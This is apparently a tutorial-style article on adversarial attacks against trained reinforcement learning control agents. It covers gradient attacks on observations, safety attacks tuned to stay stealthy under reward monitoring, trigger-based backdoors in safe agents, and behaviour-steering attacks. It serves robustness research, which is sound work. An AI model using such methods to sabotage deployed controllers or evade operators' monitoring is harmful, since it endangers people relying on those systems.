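# Adversarial attacks on trained reinforcement learning agents: cutting reward and breaking safety constraints

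## Background: trained agents, rewards and safety costs

A self-driving car can learn to drive by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. Suppose the car earns reward for speed and must not hit obstacles. After training, an attacker who can tamper with its sensors, its controls or the road can do harm in two ways. A performance attack cuts the reward the car collects, for example by making it late. A safety attack makes the car break a constraint, in this case by hitting an obstacle, possibly while still arriving on time. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) use almost the same example in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* to argue that the two harms are not comparable, since some lost reward is tolerable and a collision may be catastrophic.

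### Agents, policies and returns

The program that drives the car is the agent. At each time step the world has a state *s*, which includes the car's position and speed and the positions of all obstacles. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of sensor readings, which may be partial or noisy. It then takes an action *a*, such as setting the steering angle and throttle, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written π(a|s) for the probability of action *a* in state *s*. In modern work the policy is a neural network. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) use separate symbols for state and observation in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. Many others, including Liu and colleagues, assume that an untampered observation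 equals the state and write *s* for both.

Each step yields a reward *r*, and the sum of rewards over an episode is the return. Formulas usually discount later rewards by a factor γ a little below 1:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in state *s* and follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* first and then follows the policy. These functions aren't known exactly in a complicated environment, so training procedures fit a second neural network, called the critic, to estimate them. The critic is also useful to an attacker, because it ranks actions by their long-run consequences and the attacker can look for disastrous actions among the lowest-ranked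 ones.

### Safety as a second signal

Subtracting a fine from the car's reward for every collision can keep it off obstacles, but the right fine is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for testing safe agents, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly and paying the fines, and it will learn to do so in training. Alternatively, designers can choose the acceptable collision rate in advance and have the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets that rate.

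The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) makes this precise. It adds to the reward a separate signal, the cost *c*, which is positive when the agent does something unsafe. Costs have value functions and critics of their own, built in the same way as those for reward. Writing V_r for expected return and V_c for expected total cost from the start of an episode, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \kappa$$

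where κ is a threshold that the designer chooses. In the benchmark paper that accompanied Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, charge a cost of 1 for every unsafe step and set the limit at 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. An agent can therefore spend 2.5% of its time doing unsafe things and still count as safe.

The constraint also applies only to the average cost across episodes. With κ at 5, a driving policy that has no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 40 in the tenth satisfies the constraint, because its average cost is 4. This guarantee is weaker than the word "constraint" suggests, and much weaker than an engineer would want for a car.

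### The Lagrange multiplier and PPO-Lagrangian

Standard training algorithms maximise one number and have no slot for a constraint. The usual remedy is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which folds the constraint into the objective:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_{\pi} \; V_r^{\pi} - \lambda \, (V_c^{\pi} - \kappa)$$

Here λ is the adjustable fine from the car example. Training alternates between two updates. The policy improves against the current objective, and then λ moves in proportion to how far the cost is over or under its limit:

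$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \lambda + \eta \, (V_c^{\pi} - \kappa)\big)$$

With κ = 5 and a step size η of 0.01, an average cost of 12 raises λ by 0.07, and an average cost of 3 lowers it by 0.02. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price of constraint violation.

PPO-Lagrangian applies this idea to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. For each action the agent tried, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same state. It makes actions with positive advantage more likely, and clips the change so that no single update moves the policy far. PPO-Lagrangian works the same way but replaces the reward advantage A_r with A_r − λA_c, where A_c is how much more cost the action incurs than the policy's average in that state. Suppose that squeezing past a lorry has a reward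 advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.5. The net advantage is +0.5 at λ = 1, so training encourages the manoeuvre, but −1 at λ = 2, so training discourages it.

Across 18 Safety Gym environments, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6% as much as plain PPO did, but earned only 24% of plain PPO's return. The loss of return can depend heavily on the cost limit. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a task in which a simple robot steers past hazards to a goal. The agents averaged a return of 6.6 with a cost limit of 10, and 22.8 with a limit of 25.

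The simple update for λ responds to accumulated violations, so it reacts late and then overshoots, and the cost swings above and below the limit during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, damped the swings by adding terms that respond to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing. Liu and colleagues trained their main victims with this variant. In one of their tasks, which is close to the opening example, a simulated car earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses one or breaks a speed limit. Without an attack, the trained car was very safe by the usual standard, averaging a return of 561 and a cost of 0.16 per episode against a limit of 5.

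Lagrangian agents are still common targets of attack. The victims in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include teams of agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian.

These victims use the multiplier only during training. The trained agent is a network that maps observations to actions, and no part of it checks the cost against κ while the car is driving. Its safety therefore depends entirely on the network choosing careful actions for the observations it receives.

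### Adversarial examples

Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which researchers first explored in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network's output changes a great deal. The alteration is usually limited by a perturbation budget ε, which is the most the attacker may change each coordinate of the input. For an image the coordinates are pixel values, and for the car they might be its measured speed and distance to the next obstacle.

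In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function, small changes add up if they all push the output the same way. For example, if a function has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, shifting every input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output will raise it by 1. If they are right, an agent that reads a few sensors should be less vulnerable than one that reads a camera image, though how much less has to be measured by experiment.

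Their recipe for building such inputs is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker picks a quantity J to increase, computes its gradient with respect to the input *x*, and moves every coordinate by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

For a classifier, J is the error on the correct label. One tested network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

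FGSM takes a single step, and it trusts that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to the edge of the budget. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that its designers wanted speed and were not looking for the best possible perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

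$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t}))\big)$$

If a coordinate has changed by more than ε from its original value, the projection Π_ε reduces the change to exactly ε. Despite the word "descent" in the method's name, an attacker who wants to increase J moves up the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits the method to Madry and colleagues and describes it as the standard benchmark for testing defences.

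A small invented example shows both methods at work. Let the car's observation have two coordinates, scaled speed *v* = 0.50 and scaled gap to the obstacle *g* = 0.30, and let ε be 0.05. The attacker may then report any speed from 0.45 to 0.55 and any gap from 0.25 to 0.35. Suppose that the expected future cost of the action the policy takes depends on the reported values as follows:

$$J(v, g) = 1 + 3(g - 0.30) - 2(v - 0.50) - 50(v - 0.50)^2$$

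With the true readings, J is 1. The gradient there is −2 for speed and +3 for the gap, so reporting a lower speed or a wider gap makes the car drive more dangerously. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and changes the readings to (0.45, 0.35), which raises J to 1.125.

PGD with α = 0.02 does better:

| Step | Reported speed | Reported gap | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
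| 1 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 1.17 |

After the first step, the slope for speed is zero, so PGD leaves the reported speed at 0.48, which FGSM overshot. In the third step, the reported gap would reach 0.36, so the projection returns it to 0.35. The result, 1.17, is the most this attacker can get within the budget. The attack changes only the reported values, so the car's real speed is still 0.50 and the real gap is still 0.30.

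An agent has no correct label for the attacker to work against, so the attacker uses the critic instead. To make an agent unsafe, Liu and colleagues look for a false observation s̃ within the budget that maximises Q_c(s, π(s̃)), the expected future cost of the action the agent takes in response. The gradient runs backwards through the critic to the action, and then through the policy to the observation. The critic receives the true state *s* because the action takes effect there and because critics can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. The attack allows up to 200 optimisation steps but usually settles after a few, within 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to repeat at every time step in many control problems. It requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the victim's network and can compute gradients through it.

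### Attacks after training and attacks during it

In all of these attacks, the victim is an agent that has finished training. Liu and colleagues keep the network's weights and the environment's random seeds fixed when they compare attackers. The attacker can change the policy's input or what happens to its output, but not the policy itself.

Other attacks happen during training. Poisoning corrupts the data or rewards from which an agent learns, so that it learns the wrong behaviour. With a backdoor, the agent behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Weiran Guo, Guanjun Liu and colleagues built a backdoor for safe agents in *PNAct* (2025). In their scenario, a user outsources the training to an attacker or downloads a ready-made policy from one. The attacker trains the policy to imitate a safe agent in ordinary episodes and a reckless one in episodes that contain the trigger, five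 vases arranged in a cross.

In one version, a robot had to reach a goal under a cost limit of 25. With the vases in random places, the backdoored agent averaged a cost of 22.9. With the vases in the cross, its cost rose to 55.2 and its return went up slightly, from 21.0 to 24.3. An agent trained by the same safe method without the backdoor averaged a cost of 28.2 with random vases and 31.4 with the cross, so the increase came mainly from the backdoor training rather than the layout.

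A user who suspects a backdoor can remove it by retraining the agent from scratch with a trusted procedure. This retraining does not protect against FGSM or PGD, because they exploit a weakness that arises even when nobody tampers with training.

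## Two aims of an attacker: less reward, or a broken constraint

FGSM and PGD work for any quantity J that an attacker can differentiate, so the harm they do depends on which J the attacker chooses. Let ν stand for the attacker's rule. At each step it takes the true state *s* and returns a false observation ν(s), which must lie in B(s), the set of observations within the budget ε of the truth. The victim acts on ν(s) instead of *s*, and π∘ν denotes the behaviour that results. A performance attack solves

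$$\min_{\nu} V_r^{\pi \circ \nu} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nu(s) \in B(s) \text{ for every } s$$

and a safety attack solves

$$\max_{\nu} V_c^{\pi \circ \nu} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nu(s) \in B(s) \text{ for every } s$$

Both problems permit the same perturbations and differ only in the objective. Liu and colleagues proved that some deterministic ν achieves the highest cost, so an attacker seeking it gains nothing by randomising.

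An attacker who pushes the car instead of falsifying its readings can also aim either to cut reward or to break a constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary who disturbs the system at every step, and distinguishes performance attacks from safety attacks. Its training method uses a separate adversary network for each.

### A car with four choices

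An invented example shows how different the results of the two objectives can be. A car makes one choice per trip on a road beside a cliff, and its policy always makes the same choice. The safety rule requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from the edge. The cost is the number of steps on which the car breaks that rule, and the limit κ on this cost is 1.

| Choice | Reward | Cost | Closest approach to the edge |
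|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 6 m |
| Keep to the slow lane | 6 | 0 | 5 m |
| Take the cliff shortcut | 10 | 5 | 1 m |
| Drive off the road at once | 2 | 9 | 3 m past it |

A well-trained car keeps to the slow lane, which has the higher reward of the two choices within the limit. Suppose the attacker has a large enough budget to induce any of the four choices.

An attacker who minimises reward makes the car stand still, so the passengers never arrive, but the car breaks no safety constraint. An attacker who maximises cost makes the car drive off the road. A stationary car can be dangerous in real traffic, but this cost signal doesn't include that danger, and the definitions cover only the constraint that the designer wrote down.

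Surprisingly, an attacker can break the constraint by maximising the car's reward, the same quantity that ordinary training raises. The car then takes the shortcut, which increases its reward from 6 to 10 but brings its cost to five times the limit. Anyone who monitors only the reward sees an unusually good trip.

### What counts as a broken constraint

In a CMDP, the victim breaks its constraint when its expected cost exceeds κ, so a safety attack succeeds if it achieves

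$$V_c^{\pi \circ \nu} > \kappa$$

The limit applies to an average, so a car that took the shortcut on one trip in five and the slow lane on the rest would still be within it.

Li and colleagues use a stricter rule. They give every state *x* a number h(x), which is zero or more if the state is safe, and the constraint fails if h(x) is below zero in any state that the system visits. For the car, h is the distance to the edge minus 2 metres. Written for false observations, the safety attack becomes

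$$\min_{\nu} \; \min_{t} \; h(x_t)$$

and it succeeds if the result is negative. If chance makes several trajectories possible, Li and colleagues take the worst of them, however unlikely it is. The car that takes the shortcut on one trip in five is therefore unsafe by their rule.

The two rules also rank violations differently, because cost adds up over time and the smallest h depends only on the worst step. A car that drives 1.9 metres from the edge for 100 steps has a cost of 100, but its h never falls below −0.1. A car that goes 3 metres past the edge for a single step has a cost of 1 and an h of −5. An attacker therefore prefers the first violation when maximising cost and the second when minimising h.

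Engineers can also write the constraint as a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what a measured signal must do over time. Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider tasks of the form

$$\Phi = F\varphi_g \wedge G\varphi_c$$

Here F means "finally", G means "always" and ∧ means "and". The formula requires the system to reach its goal φ_g within a time limit and to obey the safety rule φ_c throughout.

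STL also assigns each formula a robustness value ρ, which is positive if the system satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. A single condition, such as "the distance to the goal is under 5 metres", has a margin as its robustness: 5 minus the actual distance. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, "finally" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. A trip along the shortcut, sampled at three moments, could look like this:

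| Moment | Distance to edge | Safety margin | Distance to goal | Goal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m | 3 | 40 m | −35 |
| 2 | 1 m | −1 | 20 m | −15 |
| 3 | 4 m | 2 | 3 m | 2 |

The robustness of the goal part is 2, because the car reached the goal. The robustness of the safety part is −1, because the car once came a metre too close to the edge. The whole formula takes the smaller value, −1, so the trip violates the formula.

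A car that stands still 40 metres from its goal also violates Φ. Its goal margin stays at −35 and its safety margin at 4, so the robustness of Φ is −35. This is far lower than for the car on the shortcut, although only the shortcut is dangerous. A safety attack therefore has to target Gφ_c alone, and Jiang and colleagues count an attack as effective only if the robustness of Gφ_c is negative.

If the safety margin is h(x), the robustness of Gφ_c is the smallest h over the trip. The STL rule is then nearly the same as the stepwise rule, except that Li and colleagues require safety forever, while Jiang and colleagues require it up to a time limit. But STL can also express timing. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, a cart must bring its pole almost upright within two seconds and hold it there for one second, so a controller can violate the requirement by doing too little.

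### Effectiveness, stealthiness and temptation

Liu and colleagues measure an attack on a constrained agent with two numbers. Effectiveness is the increase in expected cost, and reward stealthiness is the increase in expected return:

$$J_E = V_c^{\pi \circ \nu} - V_c^{\pi} \qquad\qquad J_S = V_r^{\pi \circ \nu} - V_r^{\pi}$$

An attack is effective if J_E is above zero, and stealthy if J_S is zero or more. For the car, which earns 6 at no cost when nobody interferes, the three attackers score as follows:

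| Attacker's objective | The car's choice | J_E | J_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise reward | Stand still | 0 | −6 |
| Maximise cost | Drive off the road | +9 | −4 |
| Maximise reward | Take the shortcut | +5 | +4 |

Only the attacker who maximises reward is both effective and stealthy.

An attack can be "effective", meaning that J_E is positive, while the cost stays under its limit. One of Liu and colleagues' attacks raised the average cost of their simulated racing car from 0.16 to 3.7, still below the limit of 5. To tell whether an attack broke the constraint, a reader needs the cost under attack and the limit κ as well as the increase.

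The success of the reward-maximising attacker isn't a quirk of the numbers in the example. Call a policy feasible if its expected cost is at most κ, and let π* be the optimal policy, meaning the feasible policy with the highest return. Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if its return is higher than that of π*. They then show that every tempting policy violates the constraint. The proof is by contradiction:

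1. Suppose that some tempting policy π′ satisfies the constraint. Then π′ is feasible.
2. No feasible policy has a higher return than π*, so the return of π′ is at most that of π*.
3. But π′ is tempting, so its return is higher than that of π*. This contradicts step 2, so π′ can't satisfy the constraint.

The shortcut is the only tempting policy in the example. The proof requires only that π* is the best feasible policy. It doesn't depend on expected cost, so it also works if "feasible" means that h never falls below zero or that the system satisfies an STL formula.

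It follows that if an attacker raises the return of an optimal victim, the victim must be breaking its constraint. As Liu and colleagues state, this result requires a budget large enough for the attacker to raise the return and a victim that is optimal to begin with. The second condition is hard for a trained neural network to meet. For example, training might produce a car that always stands still. An attacker who maximises the car's reward under a small budget might only move it into the slow lane, which would raise the return from 0 to 6 and leave the car safe.

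Whether tempting policies exist depends on the limit κ as well as on the road. If the designer raises κ from 1 to 5, the shortcut becomes feasible. No policy earns more reward, so the shortcut is optimal and there is no tempting policy left for a reward-maximising attacker to steer the agent towards. Liu and colleagues leave such problems aside, because a designer can solve them by maximising reward and ignoring the constraint.

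Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker has reason to keep the reward up, because a sharp fall may warn operators in time to stop the attack. In their view, operators can easily monitor speed, acceleration and distance to the goal, whereas a safety signal often gives no warning until a collision. This reasoning holds only if nobody is monitoring the cost. An operator who logged every approach within 2 metres of the cliff would notice the shortcut on the first trip.

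Their definition is also one-sided, since an attack that greatly raises the reward still counts as stealthy. They defend this on practical grounds, because an operator can set an alarm for a late arrival, but it is hard to say how early is suspicious. They acknowledge that a two-sided definition, which penalises any change in reward, would be stricter and leave the attacker fewer options. An operator who investigated every trip whose reward differed from 6 by more than 3 would notice all three attacks.

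Jiang and colleagues define "stealthy" differently. They call an attack stealthy if the robustness of the goal is at least as high when computed from the altered readings as from the true ones. Such an attack can deceive an operator who relies on the same sensors as the victim, even if the victim is failing at its task. In one of their experiments, a robot reached its goal in more than 95% of runs without an attack and in 19.6% under the strongest attack, which still met their definition. Liu and colleagues define stealth by the return the victim actually earns, so for them such a drop would normally mean the attack isn't stealthy.

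### Why cutting reward need not break safety

In the example, the attacker who minimises reward leaves the car safe. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is to be expected for a whole class of agents, those that train on the robustness of an STL formula as their reward. Let A be the best goal margin that the agent has achieved so far in the episode, and B the worst safety margin so far. The argument has four premises:

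1. The agent's reward at each step is the robustness of Φ up to that step, which is the smaller of A and B.
2. The agent has been safe so far, so B is positive.
3. The agent has not reached its goal yet, so A is negative.
4. The attacker picks the false observation that makes this reward as low as possible.

The second and third premises imply that A is the smaller of the two numbers, so the reward equals A. An attacker who wants a low reward will therefore try to keep the agent away from its goal. If A is −15 and B is 3, moving the car 2 metres closer to the cliff lowers B to 1 but leaves the reward at −15, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra danger.

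One step in this argument needs more care than Jiang and colleagues give it, because A may not stay smaller than B whatever the attacker does. If the attacker could push B below A, endangering the car would lower the reward. In the example this can't happen while the car is 20 metres from its goal, because A is −15 and driving off the road lowers B only to −5. But if the designer had measured the distance to the goal in kilometres and the distance to the edge in metres, A would be −0.015, and an attacker could lower the reward considerably by sending the car over the cliff. The argument therefore depends on how the designer scaled the two margins.

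Even where this argument holds, it shows only that the attacker is indifferent to safety. With the margins in metres, a car that parks 40 metres from its goal and a car that drives off the road at the same spot both have a reward of −35, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either outcome. An attack that keeps a car from its destination may still make it hit something by accident. Accordingly, Jiang and colleagues formally claim only that a reward-cutting attack cannot guarantee a safety violation. They don't guarantee one for their own safety attack either, and rely on experiments to show that it causes more violations.

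Some evidence suggests that the conclusion extends beyond STL rewards. Liu and colleagues ran a reward-minimising attack on agents in four tasks with ordinary rewards, and the average cost never exceeded 1.4, against a limit of 5. In three of the tasks, agents earned reward for running fast and incurred cost for exceeding a speed limit. Slowing such an agent down reduces its reward but also makes it safer, so these three tasks favoured the conclusion.

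Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the two aims overlap when the objective under attack already includes a penalty for cost. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, trains a policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost. An attacker who minimises this objective can lower the reward, raise the cost, or do both. For the car with λ = 1, the combined scores are 0 for standing still, 6 for the slow lane, 5 for the shortcut and −7 for driving off the road. The attacker now makes the car drive off the road because that gives the lowest score.

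The attacker switches from making the car park to making it drive off once λ exceeds about 0.22. The car chooses the slow lane over the shortcut only when λ exceeds 0.8. So in this example, any penalty heavy enough to keep the car safe in normal use also makes the worst violation the best choice for an attacker minimising the combined objective. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' result. Their victims trained with PPO-Lagrangian, but their attacker minimised the reward alone.

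Experimental support for the concession is mixed. Jiang and colleagues compared an agent trained on an STL reward with four trained by constrained optimisation, and attacked all of them by lowering a critic's estimate of value. At the largest attack budget, in a task where a robot steers past hazards to a goal, the attack caused violations in 7.6% of runs for the STL agent and 12.6% to 18.0% for the others, which fits the concession. But in a task where a car drives round a circle, the figures were 16.8% for the STL agent and 10.8% to 12.8% for the others, which contradicts it.

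The two aims also coincide when a fall or crash ends the reward. Suppose the designer of the four-choice car adds a bonus of 3 for every trip that the car finishes on the road, even if it never moves. The rewards become 3 for standing still, 9 for the slow lane, 13 for the shortcut and still 2 for driving off. An attacker who wants to minimise reward now makes the car drive off. In many standard control tasks, the agent likewise earns reward only while it stays upright. Jiang and colleagues tested one such task, in which a cart balances a pole. At a budget of 0.03, an attack trained to lower the reward made the controller fail in every run, while their own safety attack did so in 46% of runs.

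So whether reward attacks harm safety depends on the victim's reward function. The literature on self-driving cars, for example, defines the reward in two ways. In Liu and colleagues' version, the car is rewarded for arriving quickly and collisions count only as cost, so an attacker can cut the reward by making the car late. In another version, the reward includes a large penalty for accidents, so the obvious way to cut it is to cause one.

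### Steering the victim into a chosen behaviour

The version with the accident penalty comes from Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, who are interested in attackers with a different aim altogether. Such an attacker might make a car slow down at a particular crossing to create congestion there, or steer it towards a particular shop. An attacker of a recommendation system might want it to promote certain products, whatever that does to the satisfaction of its users. Yamabe and colleagues call these behaviour-targeted attacks. The attacker specifies a target policy π_tgt and looks for false observations that make the victim imitate it:

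$$\min_{\nu} D(\pi \circ \nu, \; \pi_{tgt})$$

where D measures how much the two behaviours differ. They distinguish this from an enchanting attack, which lures the victim into a chosen final state but leaves the route open.

An attacker can also aim to cause an accident. In their conference slides, Yamabe and colleagues contrast an attacker who wants the car to have any accident with one who specifies the route, the time and the vehicle it should hit from the side. In *RAT*, Fengshuo Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that reward is usually too general a measure to capture complex safety requirements, so an attacker who only reduces reward may miss the most dangerous behaviour.

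Formally, a behaviour-targeted attack is the more general problem. The attacker has their own reward, R_tgt, which is highest when the victim does exactly what the attacker wants. As Yamabe and colleagues point out, setting R_tgt to the negative of the victim's reward gives the attacker who minimises reward. Setting it to the victim's cost gives the attacker who maximises expected cost. Behaviour targeting is a separate aim in practice because R_tgt needn't have anything to do with the victim's reward or cost. Suppose the car has two slow lanes, each with a reward of 6 and a cost of 0, and one of them passes a shop whose owner has paid the attacker. An attack that moves the car from one lane to the other has J_E = 0 and J_S = 0, so an operator who monitors both reward and cost will see nothing unusual.

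The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's network to do this. Yamabe and colleagues' method starts from recordings of the desired behaviour, and 20 episodes are enough. The attacker then trains an adversarial policy, a network that takes the true state and outputs a false observation within the budget. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the victim's behaviour from the recordings. The adversarial policy earns reward when the discriminator mistakes the victim's behaviour for the recorded behaviour. The victim is part of the attacker's environment, which takes in a false observation and returns a new state, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the adversarial policy without gradients from the victim.

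An earlier paper, *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), applies the same construction to an attacker who perturbs the victim's actions. That attacker needs the environment and either a working copy of the victim or a substitute.

Yamabe and colleagues used their method to make simulated robot arms do the opposite of the tasks they had learned. The attacker could shift each coordinate of the observation by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Under attack, an arm trained to open a window scored 3,962 on closing it, near the 4,543 scored by a policy trained to close it. Random noise of the same size produced a score of 947. A PGD attack with full access to the victim's network reached only 1,666, because it computed each false observation separately, without factoring in later steps.

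The reverse was much harder. Under attack, an arm trained to close a window scored only 566 on opening it, while a policy trained to open it scored 4,508. Other attacks did no better, including two that had access to the attacker's reward function. Yamabe and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the target behaviour is from the victim's normal behaviour. A false observation can only make the victim take actions it would take in some other situation, and an arm trained to close windows may have few actions that would open one.

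## What an attacker can change: observations, actions and dynamics

What an attacker can achieve depends on where they interfere. False observations had little success in getting a robot arm to open a window when it had been trained to close them, possibly because it had learned few commands that would open one. An attacker who could replace the arm's commands wouldn't have this problem.

An attacker can change the agent's observation or action, or the probability p(s′|s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. They can also control another agent in the same environment.

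| Route | What the attacker changes | What the victim observes |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The reading, from *s* to ν(s) | A false state |
| Actions | The command, on its way from the policy to the motors | The true state |
| Dynamics | What happens after a given action | The true state |
| Another agent | The behaviour of, say, a second car | The true state, second car included |

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also lists attacks on the reward the victim receives. A false reward can't change what a policy does if the policy has finished training and reads only observations.

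### False observations

The standard model of the loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, add the attacker's rule ν and the permitted readings B(s) to this model, and call the result a state-adversarial MDP. One step of it is

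$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s)), \qquad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a), \qquad \nu(s) \in B(s)$$

The policy receives ν(s), but the world moves on from *s*.

For a fixed policy, the expected return under the strongest possible attack satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a) \big[ R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s') \big]$$

For each permitted reading s̃, the formula gives the victim's action, the resulting reward and the expected return from the next state. The attacker picks the reading with the lowest total. Applying the formula repeatedly to any initial guess for V leads to the correct values.

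Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an attack earns nothing under one, while a policy that acts at random loses nothing because its behaviour doesn't depend on what it observes. The attacker's power therefore depends on how much the policy's actions vary across B(s). They prove that the loss of return is at most a constant times the largest such variation, measured by the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical action probabilities to 1 for no overlap. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, although no attack could reduce the return by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.01, and for a deterministic policy any change of action makes the distance 1.

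### Altered actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two ways to interfere with actions. In the first, the attacker takes over with probability α at each step and performs their own action ā instead of the victim's *a*. In the second, the attacker adds noise to every action, so that the motors carry out

$$(1 - \alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}$$

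Suppose α is 0.1, the victim steers 10° to the right and the attacker wants 30° to the left. An attacker who takes over turns the car 30° left on about one step in ten. An attacker who adds noise turns it 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6° to the right on every step. The average angle is the same, but only a takeover turns the car left. Tessler and colleagues compare a takeover to a sudden push and added noise to a constant force.

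The best defence also differs between the two models. There is always an optimal deterministic policy against takeovers, but the best policy against added noise may have to randomise, as a rock-paper-scissors player does.

In both models the attacker's choice depends only on the state. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) considers an attacker who also knows the action the victim has just chosen and can choose a replacement based on it.

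### Disturbed dynamics and other agents

An attacker can also push the victim or change how the world responds to it. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a two-player zero-sum Markov game. Both players observe the true state, the victim picks *a* and the attacker picks *b*, and the next state depends on both:

$$s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a, b), \qquad r_{\text{victim}} = r(s, a, b), \qquad r_{\text{attacker}} = -r(s, a, b)$$

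"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" trains robust agents through a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the agent loses. In the paper's simulations, the attacker pushes a one-legged robot's foot, or the torso and both feet of a running robot. The attacker may also have "super-powers", such as suddenly changing friction or mass. Both players keep learning in this game, but only the attacker learns when the victim has already finished training.

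An attacker that can apply large enough forces can always win this game, for instance by pinning the robot to the floor. Tests of robustness to forces therefore mean little without a stated limit on the size of those forces.

A related model, the robust MDP, replaces the second player with a set of possible transition probabilities, such as those for every friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8. The policy is evaluated under the worst of them.

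The same game covers an attacker who controls a second car, with *b* as that car's action. The victim's observations of that car are accurate, but the car may brake or swerve in ways the victim never encountered in training. The second car has to obey physics, so it can't push the victim without touching it.

In a team of agents, a single attack can take more than one of these routes. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* considers an attacker who falsifies the observations of only some members. The others receive true observations but have to work with teammates who act on false ones.

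### Why finding the best attack is a reinforcement learning problem

Yamabe and colleagues could train their attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning because a victim that no longer learns is part of the attacker's environment. The same holds for an attacker who wants to cut reward. Their "action" is the false reading s̃, and their reward is the negative of the victim's. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, write the attacker's transition probabilities as

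$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \tilde{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The attacker's transition probabilities and rewards depend only on the true state *s* and the altered observation s̃, so the attacker faces an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy is the strongest possible attack. The same construction works when the attacker substitutes an action or applies a force instead of altering the observation.

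In an invented example with two states, a car is either on the main road or in a car park beside it, and it can go straight or turn. On the main road, going straight earns 2 and keeps the car there, while turning earns 3 and takes it into the car park. Neither action earns anything in the car park, where turning leads back to the main road and going straight leaves the car in the car park, stopped at a barrier. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy is to go straight on the main road and turn in the car park. Its return is 20 from the main road and 18 from the car park.

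The attacker can report either state, which gives them four possible moves:

| True state | Reported state | Car's action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | Main road | Straight | 2 | Main road |
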